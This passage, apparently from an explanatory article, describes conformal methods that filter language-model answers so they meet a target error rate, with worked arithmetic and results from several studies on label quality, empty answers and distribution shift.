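The threshold for this answer is 0.6, the score of its highest-scoring wrong claim. Filtering at 0.6 also removes the true claim about Kenya. An answer with no wrong claims gets the lowest possible threshold.

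With n calibration answers and an error target of α, the system uses the k-th smallest threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 answers and a target of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the system uses the 90th smallest threshold.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, labelling its answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets by hand. Their best scoring function sampled five more answers to each question and counted how many supported each claim. For biographies, the share of answers without a wrong claim rose from under a third to about 80%, and the method kept roughly half of the claims. For search-engine questions and mathematics problems, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the method removed about a quarter of the claims for the search-engine questions and about a tenth for the mathematics problems.

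### Why the error rate holds

By the theorem, if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the probability that the filtered answer contains no wrong claim is at least 1 − α.

To see why, imagine that someone also labels the new answer and finds its threshold, which makes 100 thresholds in all. Exchangeability means that the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. If its rank is 90 or lower, it is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99, so the filter removes every wrong claim. The probability of this is 90/100. (The argument assumes no ties, which the software breaks at random.)

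The theorem holds even with a poor model or random scores, although random scores would make the filter delete many more true claims. With n labelled answers, the error target α must be at least 1/(n + 1), because no calibration threshold is high enough for a smaller target. A 1% target therefore takes at least 99 labelled answers.

The theorem also assumes that joining the remaining claims into prose doesn't add or change any claims. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 for this step, so a reader relying on the guarantee should also see the list of claims.

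### What "on average" permits

Suppose that 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard. If filtered answers contain an error 2% of the time on easy questions and 42% of the time on hard ones, the overall rate is

0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.42 = 0.10

The system meets its 10% target, but someone who asks only hard questions gets an error in 42% of answers.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. A developer usually labels one set and keeps the resulting threshold, which may be too lenient or too strict. With 99 independent examples and a 10% target error rate, the threshold's true success rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 answers into halves for calibration and testing, the measured rate had a standard deviation of about 9 points. Part of that variation came from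 testing on only 25 answers.

A developer can guarantee an average error rate of at most 10% for each group by calibrating easy and hard questions separately. This takes more labels, because a 10% target requires at least nine examples per group and a stable threshold requires many more. The system also has to recognize which group a new question belongs to. In the example, the stricter threshold for hard questions would delete more content from their answers, while the threshold for easy questions could become more lenient and let their error rate rise from 2% toward 10%.

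Smaller groups make the guarantee more specific but leave fewer examples for each threshold. This approach cannot give a separate guarantee for each question, because a new question has no labelled examples of its own.

### Empty answers

A system that always returned nothing would meet any error target, because an empty answer contains no wrong claims. A system could also meet a 10% target by returning nothing for 90% of questions and a false answer for the rest.

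Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a milder version of this problem. They filtered answers from systems in which the results of one search shape the next query. With a 95% target, 97.2% of GPT-4o-mini's answers on the HotpotQA benchmark contained no unsupported claim, but only 10.8% contained any claims. The table gives results for HotpotQA and another benchmark, TriviaQA.

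| Questions | Target | Non-empty answers | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with no unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80% | 79.8% | 53.4% | 76.9% |
| HotpotQA | 90% | 51.8% | 27.9% | 83.8% |
| HotpotQA | 95% | 10.8% | 5.2% | 78.5% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 92.6% | 81.4% | 80.7% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 78.0% | 60.3% | 89.5% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |

The small calibration sets help explain the losses at 95%. Each had 30 answers, so k is 31 × 0.95 rounded up, or 30. The system used the highest of the 30 thresholds, so a single confident error in the calibration set could make it discard most new answers. Rehman and Yeh averaged over 100 random splits, but every split reused the same 60 answers per benchmark, so the percentages are rough estimates.

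An error rate reported alone rewards silence, much as right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, report several measures of usefulness alongside it:

- the share of answers that are not empty;
- the share of non-empty answers with no wrong claim;
- the share of true claims that survive the filter;
- the share of answers that still contain enough correct information to answer the question;
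- the same share among answers that contained enough before filtering, which separates damage done by the filter from the model's own failures.

If the filter reduced the answer about Tanzania's capital to "Tanzania borders Kenya", the answer would be non-empty and true but would not contain enough information.

A better scoring function can reduce the loss of useful content. Chen and colleagues compared language models with small entailment models as scorers. On biographies, the best entailment model matched or beat the language models. They estimated that it needed about 30 to 70 times less computation than the two language models in the final comparison. Larger language models were not reliably better scorers, and at high targets every scoring function lost many true claims.

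### What the labels mean

The theorem's guarantee applies to whatever property the labels record, which is truth if people check claims against the world and support if they check them against retrieved documents. A system calibrated for support using the 1970 atlas could therefore meet its target while naming Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital.

If a judge model supplies the labels, the guarantee limits how often an answer contains a claim that this judge would reject. Errors the judge misses during calibration cannot raise the threshold. Suppose the judge passes 95% of filtered answers, but 8% of those contain an error it overlooks. Then only about 87% of filtered answers (0.95 × 0.92) are free of errors.

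In Rehman and Yeh's study, the model that wrote the answers also labelled the claims, using a reference answer and the retrieved documents. They used the same labels for calibration and testing, so the reported rates would not reflect errors that the model consistently overlooks. Chen and colleagues also used a model, GPT-5-nano, but compared a sample of its labels with human ones. Human labels can be unreliable too. Mohri and Hashimoto did their own labelling because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies.

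### Calibrating sets, systems and evidence

The same statistical argument can support guarantees about things other than a filtered answer.

Kladny and colleagues calibrate a set of answers so that it probably contains at least one acceptable answer. Their method samples answers until a running total passes a threshold, then removes near-duplicates and answers of low estimated quality. Any of these three steps can leave the set without an acceptable answer, so each has its own error allowance. If each allowance is 5%, the final set contains an acceptable answer with probability at least 0.95³, or about 86%.

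They tested the method with an overall error target of 30%. The sets averaged 1.2 answers for trivia questions and 7.4 for reports on chest X-rays. A radiologist would therefore have to choose from about seven reports, with a 70% chance that at least one was acceptable. (Software judged acceptability in these tests.)

Labelling can stop at the first acceptable answer, which reduced the checks per X-ray from 20 with an earlier method to about 4. But calibration fails if the model too often produces no acceptable answer within a fixed number of attempts, as happened in about a fifth of the calibration runs for X-rays.

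C-RAG, a method that Kang and colleagues published in 2024, bounds the risk of a retrieval system's output, as Rehman and Yeh note. Risk here means the average of a loss, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, illustrates this kind of bound. If 8% of 1,000 independently drawn test answers are wrong, a developer can be 95% confident that the system's true error rate is at most

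0.08 + √(ln 20 / 2,000) = 0.119

A bound like this helps a developer decide whether to deploy a system, but it does not identify or remove the wrong answers.

*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) describes a system that shows two sets of passages beside a claim, one that seems to support it and one that seems to refute it. Calibration ensures that if the search found a supporting passage, the supporting set includes at least one with probability at least 1 − α. The same holds for refuting passages.

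One test claim was that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on 10 February 2020. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph gave 40,625 and another gave 40,627, and the system put one in each set. On VitaminC, a benchmark with many such pairs, the supporting set included a supporting passage 92.1% of the time, against a target of 90%. The sets averaged 3.3 passages, fewer than half of which supported the claim.

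On another benchmark, FEVER, the rate was only 83.3%, although the calibration claims came from the same benchmark. Shuffling the claims before dividing them raised the rate to 88.6% on average, which suggests the original order had made the calibration and test claims systematically different. Without shuffling, using separate thresholds for groups of Wikipedia pages raised the rate to 86.9%, but Jenkins and Cardei chose this method after seeing the shortfall.

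The guarantee does not cover the system's verdict on a claim. In a small pilot with live search, the system retrieved no supporting passage for 176 of 194 claims but still labelled more than half of those claims as supported.

### Choosing among whole answers

Deleting claims works poorly when each step of an answer depends on the one before. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 had to evaluate i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It wrongly replaced i⁻²⁵ with i. The filter removed that step, so the answer stopped at i + i⁻²⁵ + i, which the user still had to evaluate.

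*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) keeps or discards whole answers instead. In the experiments, the model writes 20 answers to each question. The software multiplies the scores of the claims in each answer and keeps the answers whose product reaches a calibrated threshold. It then draws one of these answers or abstains.

Abstention starts with a weight of 0.1, and the 20 answers share the other 0.9 equally. If five answers pass, the system abstains with probability

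0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 5/20) = 0.31

If none passes, it always abstains. The guarantee holds for draws from a finite set of sampled answers plus the option to abstain. It holds for draws from the model's full distribution only in the limit as the number of samples grows.

Deletion left a very large share of solutions incomplete on competition mathematics when targets were 60% or more. Choosing among whole answers left fewer incomplete, even when abstentions were counted as incomplete. For biographies, a judge model gave deletion higher scores once abstentions were counted, probably because a shortened biography is still informative. The better method therefore depends on whether part of an answer is useful on its own.

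### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

Exchangeability can fail when users ask different questions, when developers replace the model, or when they change how it runs.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a filter calibrated on one model's answers still works on another's, using biographies, mathematics problems and search-engine questions. They supplied a suitable reference text with every question, so retrieval failures could not affect the results. They calibrated the filter on either 50 answers from the model under test or the GPT-4 answers that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled. With the GPT-4 answers, the share of error-free outputs could fall below the target, especially at high targets and on mathematics. Some entailment scorers still met the target for one model, but they kept far fewer true claims and were less consistent with other models.

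In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in new answers with plausible false ones. The share of error-free answers fell sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers restored the share to the target, but left many more answers empty. A developer would also need to know roughly how many false claims to expect.

Changing the subject of the questions between calibration and testing can have a similar effect. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, calibrated 16 models on multiple-choice questions from one subject and tested them on another, using all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. The method returned a set of options that should have contained the right answer 90% of the time. Every model fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several fell below 90% on more than half.

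Their repair gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. It helped most where the standard method had failed worst, and it made the sets somewhat larger. It needs a batch of unlabelled questions from the new subject. The theorem guarantees only 90% minus an amount that depends on how differently the scores behave in the two subjects, and a developer cannot measure that difference without labels from the new subject.

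The guarantee can fail even if the questions and the trained model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models with 12 combinations of temperature and quantization (the precision at which the model's numbers are stored). The table shows how often the set of options contained the right answer, averaged over the models, when the deployed models ran at 4-bit precision and temperature 0.5. The target was 90%.

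| Settings used for calibration | MMLU-Pro | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in deployment | 90.2% | 91.2% |
| Different, average | 63.9% | 82.7% |
| Different, worst case | 50.8% | 78.9% |
| All 12 combinations pooled | 68.6% | 81.8% |

A change of temperature can do this in the Tanzania example. Suppose calibration at temperature 1 leads the system to include every answer whose probability is at least 0.28. The set then contains Dar es Salaam (0.50) and Dodoma (0.30). At temperature 0.5, Dodoma's probability falls to 0.25, so the set contains only Dar es Salaam, which is wrong.

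The effect varied widely across models and benchmarks, and some setting changes made the sets larger than necessary. The audit covered only tasks with a fixed list of options, but filters that delete claims have the same weakness if their scores depend on the model's settings. For example, Mohri and Hashimoto's scoring function samples extra answers at temperature 1, so a different temperature would change the scores.

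Developers who know the deployment settings can calibrate with them. If the settings may vary, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating each combination separately and using the most inclusive threshold. This restored the target rate in nearly all of their tests but made the sets larger. The guarantee then holds for each of the 12 calibrated combinations, but not for any others.
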